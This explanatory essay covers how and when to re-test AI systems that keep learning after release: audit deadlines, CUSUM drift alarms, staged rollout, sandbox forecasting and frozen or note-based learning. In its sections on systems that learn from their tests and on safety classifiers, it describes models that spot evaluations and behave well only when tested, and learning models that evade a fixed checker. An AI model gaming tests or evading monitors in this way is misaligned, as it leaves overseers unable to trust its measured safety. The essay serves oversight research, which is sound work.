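New York City's Local Law 144 uses a date to set off a new test. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a bias audit for software that substantially helps decide whom they hire or promote. They can't use such a tool unless it was audited within the past year, according to testimony by Mayuga (2025), who headed the city department that enforces the law. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit.

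Compliance appears to have been poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide whether their software is covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or has no software that the law covers.

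*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when the first audits expired, and found 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 may have been late or hard to find, and some employers may have stopped using the tool. Not all the successors were new evidence, since several appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit. Some employers and auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without a version number, readers couldn't tell whether a different result meant that the tool had changed.

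New York City did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

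An annual test can still be useful, but a deadline alone is not enough. The rule also has to require data collected since the last test, a version number and a permanent copy of each report, and someone has to read the reports.

The interval should also reflect how fast the system changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the AI company G42 half marks for evaluation frequency, partly because its six-month interval was not tied to effective compute. Participants in a workshop on estimating AI risks, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), couldn't agree on how often to update their estimates. But they generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update and that a calendar alone was not enough, since it can be too slow when things change quickly and wasteful when they don't. This is a good reason to add other triggers while keeping the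 date, which is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed anything. CERRE's periodic check on accumulated updates is worth having for the same reason.

### Events and amounts

Aviation applies a strict version of the event trigger to the tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a tool keeps its approval if neither it nor its surroundings have changed. If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, but only for the parts that the change affects.

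The important feature of a re-testing rule is whether approval survives a change by default. In aviation, approval lapses after a change unless the applicant shows that it still holds, whereas under the EU's AI Act the old assessment stands unless somebody decides that the change was substantial. The aviation default would suit AI systems well, because not knowing what an update does would be a reason to test it.

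A list of events can also cover changes outside the model. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes new sensors, tools, users and workspaces, as well as fine-tuning and learning in use. Each safety-relevant change calls for an analysis of its effects, but only the larger ones may need a full new evaluation. Developers can save money by reusing what remains valid, which according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) often includes the task definitions, scoring methods and reference answers, even when they need new evidence about the model's outputs.

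*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a work of legal scholarship on government decisions, proposes that an agency should give notice and explain the expected impact when a change significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. This threshold would exclude trivial updates. A significant change might be a model that judged claims mainly on work history before retraining and relies on medical evidence afterwards, because the agency has in effect changed its rule. But somebody has to examine the model's decisions to discover such a change, so the trigger depends on monitoring.

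If a rule requires a new test after a specified event, developers can most easily avoid the test by not disclosing the event. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek listed ten releases under the single name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Only two of the nine companies marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

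The amount of training or data is harder to hide from an auditor with access to the records. A developer can measure computing power, training examples or saved memories, and require a test after, for example, every 100,000 new examples. But equal amounts can have very different effects. Bach and colleagues found that some training examples damage safety much more than others, and Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent went wrong after learning from a single refund. Counting is therefore best used as a backstop, to limit how much a system can learn before someone checks it.

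### Complaints and incidents

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed its release tests, but the problem was obvious within days of its public release. Users can notice faults that no tester thought to look for, and their reports cost the developer very little.

People notice some faults much more easily than others. A programmer sees broken code, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know how the software scored anybody else. New York relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and even people who wanted to complain had trouble. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

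Companies may not notice either. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small companies, monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days, but providers can only report incidents they detect. An incident should always lead to a new test, but a safety plan that waits for one won't prompt a test until after the first harm.

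### A drift alarm, step by step

A drift alarm tests a system a little every day and adds up the evidence. The most common method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - m - k).$$

The alarm goes off when $S(t)$ exceeds $h$. Suppose a developer sends an assistant 200 harmful requests a day and counts a failure whenever it complies. The symbols then mean:

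- $t$ is the day.
- $x(t)$ is that day's failure rate, in per cent.
- $m$ is the normal failure rate, measured on the baseline version. Here it is 2%.
- $k$ is the slack, the amount of extra failure that the rule ignores each day. Developers often set it to half the rise they want to catch. Here they want to catch a rise of one percentage point, so $k$ is 0.5.
- $S(t)$ is the running total, which starts at 0 and can't fall below it.
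- $h$ is the alarm threshold, here 2.

| Day | Failures out of 200 | $x(t)$ | $x(t) - m - k$ | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 6 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 (alarm) |

Several slightly bad days close together set off the alarm. None of them is unusual on its own, since the assistant would fail seven or more times on about one day in nine even if its true failure rate were still 2%.

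The developer has to choose between false alarms and delay. For this assistant, the averages are:

| Threshold $h$ | Time between false alarms if the rate stays at 2% | Time to an alarm if the rate jumps to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 days | 5 days |
| 4 | About 290 days | 9 days |

Doubling the threshold eliminates most false alarms but leaves the worse assistant in use for four more days. A better measurement can reduce the delay without causing more false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up mid-answer. A version with a learned score raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. Those figures leave out the cases the detector missed.

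The developer also has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review or switching off a feature. For a safety failure, a sensible first response would be to stop the system from learning while people investigate.

### When the alarm is wrong

These averages assume that the developer knows the normal failure rate and that each day's results are independent, which is often untrue of real systems. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM to look for growing differences in accuracy between groups of simulated patients. At one threshold, CUSUM gave 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. These errors depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease. A threshold that suited one sample didn't transfer to another, so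 a hospital probably can't copy its alarm settings from another hospital.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms on long language-model conversations with built-in drift. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to two other models detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one and 1 of 18 in the other. In conversations where errors also built up by themselves, performance began to fall at the first turn, so there was no normal period to measure. If a developer takes the baseline $m$ from a system's first month in use, it may likewise include some of the drift, so it should come from the version that passed the assessment.

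An alarm can also go off because the test has changed. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) collected 786 successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and changed only the date in the system prompt. On each of eight other plausible dates, between 67.9% and 84.9% of the jailbreaks still worked. More than half failed on at least one of those dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. Harmless prompts were much more stable. A developer who replays old jailbreaks daily with the current date could therefore see drift in a model that hasn't changed. Keeping the date fixed in these tests removes the problem.

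Some alarms adjust their own thresholds. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), on groups of interacting AI agents, describes one designed to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. This saves a lot of tuning, but if the threshold keeps adjusting after the system has deteriorated, the alarm could stop flagging the worse behaviour. A developer could deliberately cause the same problem by resetting $S$ to zero and measuring a new $m$ after every update.

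### The cost of testing every version

A daily alarm combines evidence from many days. Approving a particular version before release takes more tests at once. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates to tell apart. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 prompts, and telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800.

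A model on a five-hour cycle has about five updates a day, so testing every update takes 19,000 prompts a day. A large company could easily afford that for one type of failure, especially if software does the scoring. But if a million users each had a copy that learned separately and updated at the same pace, testing every version would take 19 billion prompts a day, almost fifty times the traffic that Cursor reported for Tab.

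Drift alarms need fewer prompts, but running them on a million copies at 200 prompts each would still take 200 million prompts a day. Even with the higher threshold, there would be about 3,400 false alarms a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every step would be ideal, but they consider it infeasible for systems that learn often and separately for each user. They propose forecasting how behaviour will develop instead.

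Testing a sample of copies is more practical. If 1% of the copies have become dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Running 3,800 prompts on each sampled copy takes 1.14 million prompts, which is expensive but possible. The developer then has a good chance of learning that the problem exists, but still has to find the other 10,000 or so dangerous copies.

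Detecting that a model has changed is far cheaper than finding out whether the change matters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the model's probabilities for possible answers over time. On small open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method of that kind.

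These checks are useful for models that are supposed to stay the same. A customer can run one every hour and pay for a proper test only after it detects an unannounced update. On a model that learns every day, the check would go off every day, so the customer couldn't use it to decide when a proper test is needed.

### Evaluations with an expiry date

Several proposals from 2026 would give test results an expiry date. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wants regulators to require validity horizons, which state how long an evaluation should count. He combines them with limits on how far a system may drift before re-evaluation starts automatically, and with logs of what the system has learned. He also proposes continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

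Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers) shows why an end date matters for a safety argument. The company routinely assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would also stay below the dangerous level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends asking how long such an argument remains valid, and why. It also recommends stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, because the developer will meanwhile be working to add many of the abilities that could undermine it.

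The right period between tests depends heavily on the system. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that a stable classifier might go years between certifications, while an AI agent in a changing market might need a new one within weeks. These examples are illustrative, not measured. A developer with test data could calculate a maximum period. If a system fails 2% of the time, the acceptable limit is 5%, and the failure rate of the fastest-drifting test copy rose by half a percentage point a month, the result should expire in at most $(5-2)/0.5 = 6$ months. Behaviour can also get much worse suddenly, so the developer should choose a shorter period and keep the drift alarm running.

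Zietsman proposes that each document governing an AI system, such as its system prompt, include expiry conditions that state its maximum age, the events that end its validity sooner, and who must start the review. The proposal promotes Zietsman's own framework, but naming a responsible person is a good idea under any framework. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for something similar for the tests themselves, including what should make people reconsider a test and how they will track its versions.

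Under continuous certification, a regulator with a live feed still needs to know what to look for and when to act, so the approach is not necessarily stricter than an expiry date. Abraham and Bucknall propose a more definite scheme. A large change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. Measured drift in other behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a filter or a system prompt, would go into a disclosure log within a fixed time. They leave the exact thresholds open and admit that companies might tune their models to the tests. Still, frequent triggers would be manageable because not every trigger would require a full re-evaluation.

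### Staged release and rollback

Alarms take time to detect a bad version, so developers also need to limit the harm it can do in the meantime. One way is a staged release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, and an update raises its failure rate on them from 2% to 3%. That means 100 extra harmful answers a day, or 500 over the five days that the alarm takes on average. If only 1% of users have the update, the expected total over those five days is five.

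The small group makes problems harder to find if the developer relies on real conversations to find them. With 1% of users, the developer would have only about 100 harmful requests a day to examine, and rarer dangers might not appear at all. Users' ratings can also mislead, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

When every user's copy learns separately, there is no single new version to release in stages, but a developer could turn learning on for 1% of accounts and leave the others frozen as a comparison. If only the learning group starts to fail more often, the learning is the more likely cause, whereas a rise in both groups probably means that users' requests have changed.

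Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, is harder when a system drifts gradually, because the version from just before the alarm may already be bad. The CUSUM total helps indicate how far to go back, since the change probably began after the total was last at zero. In the example that was day 2, so the developer should consider restoring that version, not the one from day 6. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest building rollback into the system, with circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when monitors detect trouble. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, so that its behaviour doesn't become too hard to predict.

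A rollback can't recover refunds that an agent has already paid. Companies also have a reason to delay a rollback, since it erases useful learning. Restoring old weights but keeping the user's newer notes may create a combination that nobody has tested. Developers should therefore save the weights and memories together, and decide before release which test results will force a rollback.

### Systems that learn from their tests

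A system that learns from its interactions may also learn from being tested. Barez warns that it could learn to pass evaluations without becoming safe. To guard against this, the developer can test a copy of the system with learning switched off, then delete the copy. The developer can still fit the system to reused test questions, so it should change the questions regularly and keep some private.

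Models also increasingly detect tests, and the same 200 harmful requests every morning would be particularly easy to detect. If the assistant refuses those but complies more often with harmful requests from real users, $x(t)$ stays near 2% and the alarm does not go off, however high the real failure rate becomes. A developer can make the tests look more like ordinary work or check a sample of real conversations, though checking conversations intrudes on users' privacy.

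Barez proposes looking inside the model as well, to check whether the mechanisms that produce refusals are still intact after the latest updates. This could take less work than running thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. But researchers have mostly developed these methods on models that don't change, and the tools for tracking a mechanism while the model keeps learning are not yet mature.

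## Can testing before release cover what a system may learn later?

A drift alarm goes off only after a system has started to change. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory-centred evaluation, which follows the path of a system's behaviour over time. Before release, testers would let copies of the system learn from many different experiences and record how their behaviour changed. They would then use these records to forecast how each customer's copy is likely to develop. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tried the whole method.

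### What the testers would follow

A learning system's internal state (its weights, its memories and the conversation so far) determines how it behaves, but is of little direct use to testers. It may contain billions of numbers, few of which correspond to anything recognisable in the system's behaviour, and the numbers from one system can't be compared with those from another. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that psychologists have a similar problem. They describe people by fairly stable traits rather than by their genes and everything that has ever happened to them.

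The researchers therefore summarise the state in a behavioural profile, $b_{s,t}$, for turn $t$ of session $s$. The profile contains capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan or how well it can help with chemical synthesis. It also contains propensities, such as tendencies to refuse certain requests or answer honestly. The profile at release is $b_0$, and it changes as the system learns.

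A profile leaves out the system's tools and permissions, and individual facts it has picked up, such as a customer's billing record. These affect particular situations and aren't general traits. Two copies could have identical profiles even though only one has memorised a password, so testers would need to check for such things separately.

### The sandbox and the monitor

The sandbox is a controlled environment in which many copies of a system learn in parallel over many sessions. Testers can write the inputs themselves, including attacks. They can also simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next, as an agent does when it picks a tool. Both options make testing more realistic, because a system's behaviour affects what it learns from later. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections.

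At regular intervals, the testers switch off learning, measure the profile with ordinary benchmarks and attacks, and switch learning back on. The results should show how often ordinary use leads to a bad profile, how easily an attacker could cause one, and whether a dangerous ability levels off or keeps growing.

The monitor is a separate program that learns from the sandbox records. Each training example contains a system's state, the experiences that followed and the profile testers measured afterwards. Once the system is in use, the monitor forecasts the profile of a customer's copy from the copy's current state and likely next inputs. It should also show how uncertain the forecast is and warn if the copy becomes hard to predict or someone seems to be manipulating it.

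There is already a partial method for predicting what a system will learn within a single conversation. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, Eric Bigelow and others built a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence accumulates in its context window.

### An invented chemistry tutor

Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutor that keeps notes on each student. The company wants every copy to refuse at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests. Before release, it puts 60 copies through 40 sessions each and pauses every ten sessions to test them.

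Twenty copies teach ordinary simulated students, who argue with a refusal in 5% of sessions. Another twenty teach argumentative students, who do so in 30% of sessions. The last twenty face attackers. The average refusal rates, in per cent, are:

| Sessions completed | Ordinary students | Argumentative students | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| 20 | 99 | 97 | 91 |
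| 30 | 98 | 95 | 84 |
| 40 | 98 | 93 | 76 |

For every ten sessions, the refusal rate falls by an average of 0.25 points with ordinary students and 1.5 points with argumentative ones. A very simple monitor could fit both groups with one formula. If $r$ is the current refusal rate and $u$ is the share of the next ten sessions in which the student argues, the forecast is

$$\hat r = r - 5u.$$

After release, a student, Ana, has a tutor that refuses 96.5% of harmful requests, and she argues in 40% of her sessions. The forecast refusal rate is $96.5 - 5 \times 0.4 = 94.5\%$. The company can therefore stop her tutor from learning while it still meets the limit.

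The formula also helps to detect attacks. Even a student who argued in every session would lower the refusal rate by only five points per ten sessions. With attackers, the rate fell by seven points and then eight in the last two intervals, so a fall that fast would be a good reason to investigate.

Longer forecasts are harder because Ana and the tutor affect each other. As the tutor refuses less, she has less to argue about, so $u$ will probably change too. The company also needs a way to estimate $r$ without much testing. If it has to run hundreds of test prompts on every student's copy, the monitor saves little work. It could estimate $r$ from the notes and conversations instead, but students would lose some privacy.

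Suppose none of the 20 copies with ordinary students ended below 95%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%. As with sampling copies in use, lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 copies without a failure. Even then, the result would apply to real students only if they behaved like the simulated ones.

### Small differences that grow

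A monitor can make good forecasts only if similar copies with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system, they don't. Meteorologists understand the physics of the weather well, but tiny differences that they can't measure grow until a long-range forecast is useless. In such a system, a small initial difference $d_0$ grows roughly as

$$d(t) = d_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where $t$ is time and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth.

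Suppose the difference between two tutors doubles every five sessions. A gap of 0.1 percentage points in their refusal rates becomes 3.2 points after 25 sessions, so one might refuse 97% of harmful requests while the other refuses 93.8% and breaks the limit. If the company measured the starting point ten times more precisely, its forecasts would stay equally accurate for only about 17 more sessions.

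Nobody has established whether AI systems that keep learning behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues think it plausible, because small changes can have disproportionate effects on how a model combines text, manages its memory or updates its weights. Random variation in the answers wouldn't necessarily prevent this behavior. Users could lessen or worsen it, depending on whether their reactions counteract or reinforce the changes in the system.

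Chaos would probably undermine the monitor more than the sandbox's overall statistics. A meteorologist can say how often it rains in July, but not whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Likewise, the company might still know roughly what share of tutors will fall below the limit, but it wouldn't know which ones.

### More than one stable end state

A learning system may also have several attractors, or states it tends to settle into. Which one it reaches depends on its starting state and what happens to it along the way, so sandbox testing might reveal one attractor and miss another.

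The tutor's notes could produce this effect. Suppose some of them favour answering risky questions and the others favour caution. Every week, the tutor rewrites its notes. For each new note, it picks three old ones at random and follows the majority. If a share $x$ of the old notes favours answering, the expected share among the new ones is

$$x' = x^3 + 3x^2(1-x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

Over four weeks, a tutor that starts at 40% falls to about 35%, 28%, 20% and then 10%, and eventually becomes completely cautious. One that starts at 60% rises to about 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%, and eventually favours answering every time. If all the copies in the sandbox happened to start below 50%, they would all become cautious and the test would look perfect, and running them for longer would only make the result look better.

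This invented tutor isn't chaotic, because small differences between copies soon shrink, except near the 50% mark. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that a system can have either problem alone or both.

Testers need only one example to prove that two nearly identical copies of a system can keep diverging, or that one copy can settle into a new state. To prove that neither can happen, they would have to know about every state the system could reach, so a sandbox test that finds neither problem can't rule them out. A large, realistic sandbox can still show that ordinary use rarely leads to trouble. Sandbox testing protects much less against attackers, who can search for unusual inputs that testers missed and cause bad behaviour that may continue long after they have gone.

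### Objections to the proposal

Developers might object that they already do this, since they fine-tune and attack their models before release to find out what customers could turn them into. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the aim is similar, but that current tests ignore how each copy is being used. This is a good reply for the monitor, but the sandbox is closer to an extension of existing tests, with many sessions of learning in place of one round of training.

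Another objection is that output filters and similar monitors are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep these monitors, but warn that a system may learn something the filters miss or detect too late. Developers also tune many monitors on the released version, so they may raise alarms about things the system has since learned to handle correctly.

The methods that Chan says might still work include classifiers that run during use and metamorphic testing, which checks a relationship that should hold whatever else changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Testers can check this without knowing the correct answer in every situation. But Chan says that these methods probably wouldn't be enough, and that researchers haven't yet applied them to continual learning.

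Another option, from traditional online learning, is to run a full set of tests after every learning step, but this works only for a system with well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues also accept that testers already can't cover every agent that customers might build from a language model. They think this makes trajectory testing more necessary. It also makes the testing a larger job, since a sandbox would have to cover both the agents and what each might learn.

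The most worrying possibility is that nobody can design a general-purpose learner without chaos or hidden attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that only experiments can settle this. That is a good reason to do the research, but it leaves regulators without a standard for what to accept in the meantime. They also admit that developers can ignore the proposal unless rules require it, and they leave the design of those rules to later work.

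### Partial tests since May 2026

Since the proposal appeared in May 2026, researchers have built several of the parts. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests software that plans a car's movements through a sequence of weight updates. It compares each update with the deployed version, counts the situations in which driving got worse, and reports the worst stage as well as the overall result. It also repeats the training with different random seeds, so that researchers can tell whether two cars drive differently because their software was trained in a different order or because of chance. The test is useful for studying sensitivity to small differences, but it covers only one kind of task.

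*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives AI systems long sequences of problems and can change the environment partway through. It allows any learning method, whether based on notes or weights. Systems score higher if they improve with experience, so testers would need to add safety tests during the sequence to use the benchmark as the proposed sandbox. *SCLATE* (2026) provides software for running such experiments. It schedules events over many sessions, preserves the agent's state when its software restarts, and records which component made each call to the model.

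*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes the closest thing to the monitor: a forecaster trained to predict a model's behaviour from a single reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working towards an answer. Creating the training data requires running the model many times, but the trained forecaster needs only one trace, so monitoring could take much less computation. However, it forecasts how a model will behave on related runs, not how learning will change the model.

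The most informative next experiment would train a monitor in a sandbox and then compare its forecasts with what happens to customers' copies. Until someone runs that experiment, developers have better reason to choose designs whose test results stay valid for longer.

### Freezing the weights

The simplest such design is a model whose weights don't change after release. Aviation regulators already treat such models differently from those that learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing.

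A manufacturer of learned AI, which doesn't change in operation, can use flight data to train a new version on the ground, but every new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a manufacturer can update. Learning AI keeps changing in flight, so nobody can approve each version separately, and the manufacturer would need to show that the learning process itself is safe. In its roadmap, the FAA treats this as a subject for research and says it may require new rules, such as active monitoring or repeated certification. As a plan, the roadmap doesn't itself ban learning in flight, but it offers no established route to approval.

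The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on how manufacturers train a model and how critical its function is. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first keep machine learning out of the most critical functions, even for models trained on examples labelled with correct answers. It was stricter about unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. A June 2026 draft adds reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that a model would learn in flight, because a manufacturer can train it by reinforcement and then freeze it.

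EASA also proposed general AI rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. The agency planned a further proposal for 2026 to adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

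In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says the evidence it expects includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. This is straightforward for a frozen model, but if a model's weights changed on every flight, each aircraft would soon have its own version.

#### The cost of standing still

A frozen model can still get worse because the world around it changes. EASA's paper tells regulators to ask how a company will detect declining performance and changes in the data after release. The FAA likewise expects a manufacturer to consider the full range of conditions an aircraft will meet, and to deal with any departure from that range through its ordinary in-service safety programme.

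The speed of the decline depends on the job. CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, would have no information about a software library released two months after its training. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly at release. Each month, another 2% of questions involve something that has changed since its training, and it gets only 20% of those right. Its accuracy then falls by $0.02 \times (90-20) = 1.4$ points a month and reaches about 73% after a year. If the developer wants at least 80%, it has to release a new version within about seven months.

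Freezing a system is sometimes better than updating it. In one of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, a medical program that never changed ended up performing much better than one with a careful update policy. Freezing therefore suits jobs where conditions change slowly or a mistake could be catastrophic, as long as someone keeps measuring performance.

### Learning only through readable notes

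A developer can freeze a system's weights and still let it learn by having it write notes in plain language. People can read, correct and delete these notes. Testers can also load a customer's notes into a fresh copy of the system and test the two together.

Readable notes also have a commercial advantage. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers that also collects other people's forecasts, includes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast that skills and context will be good enough for most continual learning. Developers release better models every few months, and a company that had stored its learning in the old model's weights would have to start again. A company can move notes to the new model, but it should test them there because the new model may act on them differently.

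A system's stored notes can be unsafe even when people can read them. In a study by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had written itself a set of apparently useful strategies, even though its weights never changed. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar agents, also warns that stored experiences can override a system's original constraints.

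A busy agent may also write more than anyone can check. One respondent to the survey suggested that companies filter data at the point of learning, though this could be complicated. Screening can also miss harmful training data, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

Even so, readable notes are the best default for a system that has to adapt to its users. When something goes wrong, an investigator can at least look for the note that caused it and test the system without that note.

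### Separating fixed and learning parts

If a job does require changing weights, a developer could try to keep the safety behaviour in a part of the model that never changes. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls for separating "stable" components, which hold the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn. Chan asks whether a model could have a module of core beliefs that stays constant, much as people hold on to the rules of logic more firmly than to a belief about the weather.

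Research on existing models gives mixed evidence on whether new learning changes a model's core. Chan cites Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can add a shallow "wrapper" around abilities the model already has, which suggests that new learning might leave the core largely intact. But Chan also cites Michaud and colleagues, who found that skills can depend on a broad foundation and are hard to isolate. Refusal is a likely example, because a model needs a good deal of general knowledge to recognise that a request is dangerous.

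Developers can already put new learning into an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Removing the adapter restores the baseline exactly, which makes rollback easy. But while the adapter is attached, it can change any answer, including a refusal, so preserving the original weights doesn't help much.

A separate safety classifier, like the ones Anthropic uses, avoids part of this problem. The developer could also use a copy of the original model to check the learning model. *Perspectives on continual learning* mentions this idea but says it falls far short of a guarantee. The learning model might get better at evading a checker that never improves, so the checker would need new tests too.

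### Limiting and stopping the learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest several ways to make a system easier to predict. One is a contractive update rule, under which differences between copies shrink as the copies learn from the same experiences. If $x$ and $y$ are two possible states and $f$ is the update, the rule requires

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le q\,|x-y|, \qquad q < 1.$$

With $q = 0.9$, a difference of ten points shrinks to about 1.2 after 20 updates. If all updates met this condition, small differences wouldn't grow, and copies with the same later experiences couldn't settle in different places.

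The rule also erases differences people want. If Ana taught her tutor something useful 20 sessions ago, about 88% of the effect would be gone. A strongly contractive system is predictable partly because it forgets. Developers might therefore apply the rule to refusals and leave the system freer to learn a student's level in chemistry.

A developer can also influence what a system looks for. Rewarding the system for curiosity encourages it to explore states that sandbox testing might otherwise miss, but makes it more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises makes it steadier, but may trap it in a bad state.

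The monitor's accuracy could also determine how much experience a system may accumulate. If the tutor's monitor were accurate for 20 sessions, the tutor would stop learning after 20 until it was tested again. A circuit-breaker would stop the learning earlier if something unexpected happened. For example, the monitor might forecast a refusal rate between 97% and 99%, but a test might find 95.5%. The tutor would still meet its required refusal rate, but the company should pause the learning because the forecast was wrong. The company could then restore an earlier version if necessary.

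The standard for accepting an update should stay outside the system that is learning. Chen and colleagues warn that a test can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion that selects the updates may have changed too. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses an external language model to supervise a small coding model that trains itself. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a model that grows new parts while in service, with every decision about its growth recorded. Its researchers also fixed the pass criteria for their benchmark experiments before each run, so no one could lower them after seeing the result.

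### Checking the mechanisms inside

Barez's idea of checking the mechanisms behind refusals after each update requires knowing which mechanisms those are. If researchers knew that 50 features (patterns of internal activity) produced a model's refusals, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of sampling from the vast range of possible requests.

Researchers can already measure some kinds of internal change. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (2026) follows small image-recognition models as they learn a series of tasks. After each task, the researchers show the model the same set of images and record its internal response to each one. If $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ hold the responses after tasks $a$ and $b$, the drift is

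$$D_{a \to b} = H(Z_b - Z_a),$$

where $H$ subtracts the average change across all the images. What remains shows how the model's responses to different images have moved relative to one another.

The researchers then test whether the main directions of early drift also account for later drift in models that learned the tasks in a different order. They find that early learning does shape the later directions. If large language models behaved similarly, a developer could learn from a short sandbox run which internal changes to watch for. But the tested models only sort images into a few dozen categories at most, and knowing the direction of a change doesn't show whether it affects safety.

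The economist Samuel Hammond, also quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, expects developers to compress what a model learns in a session into a small change to its weights. Before the next session, they could use probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, to check that the updated model still matches the old one.

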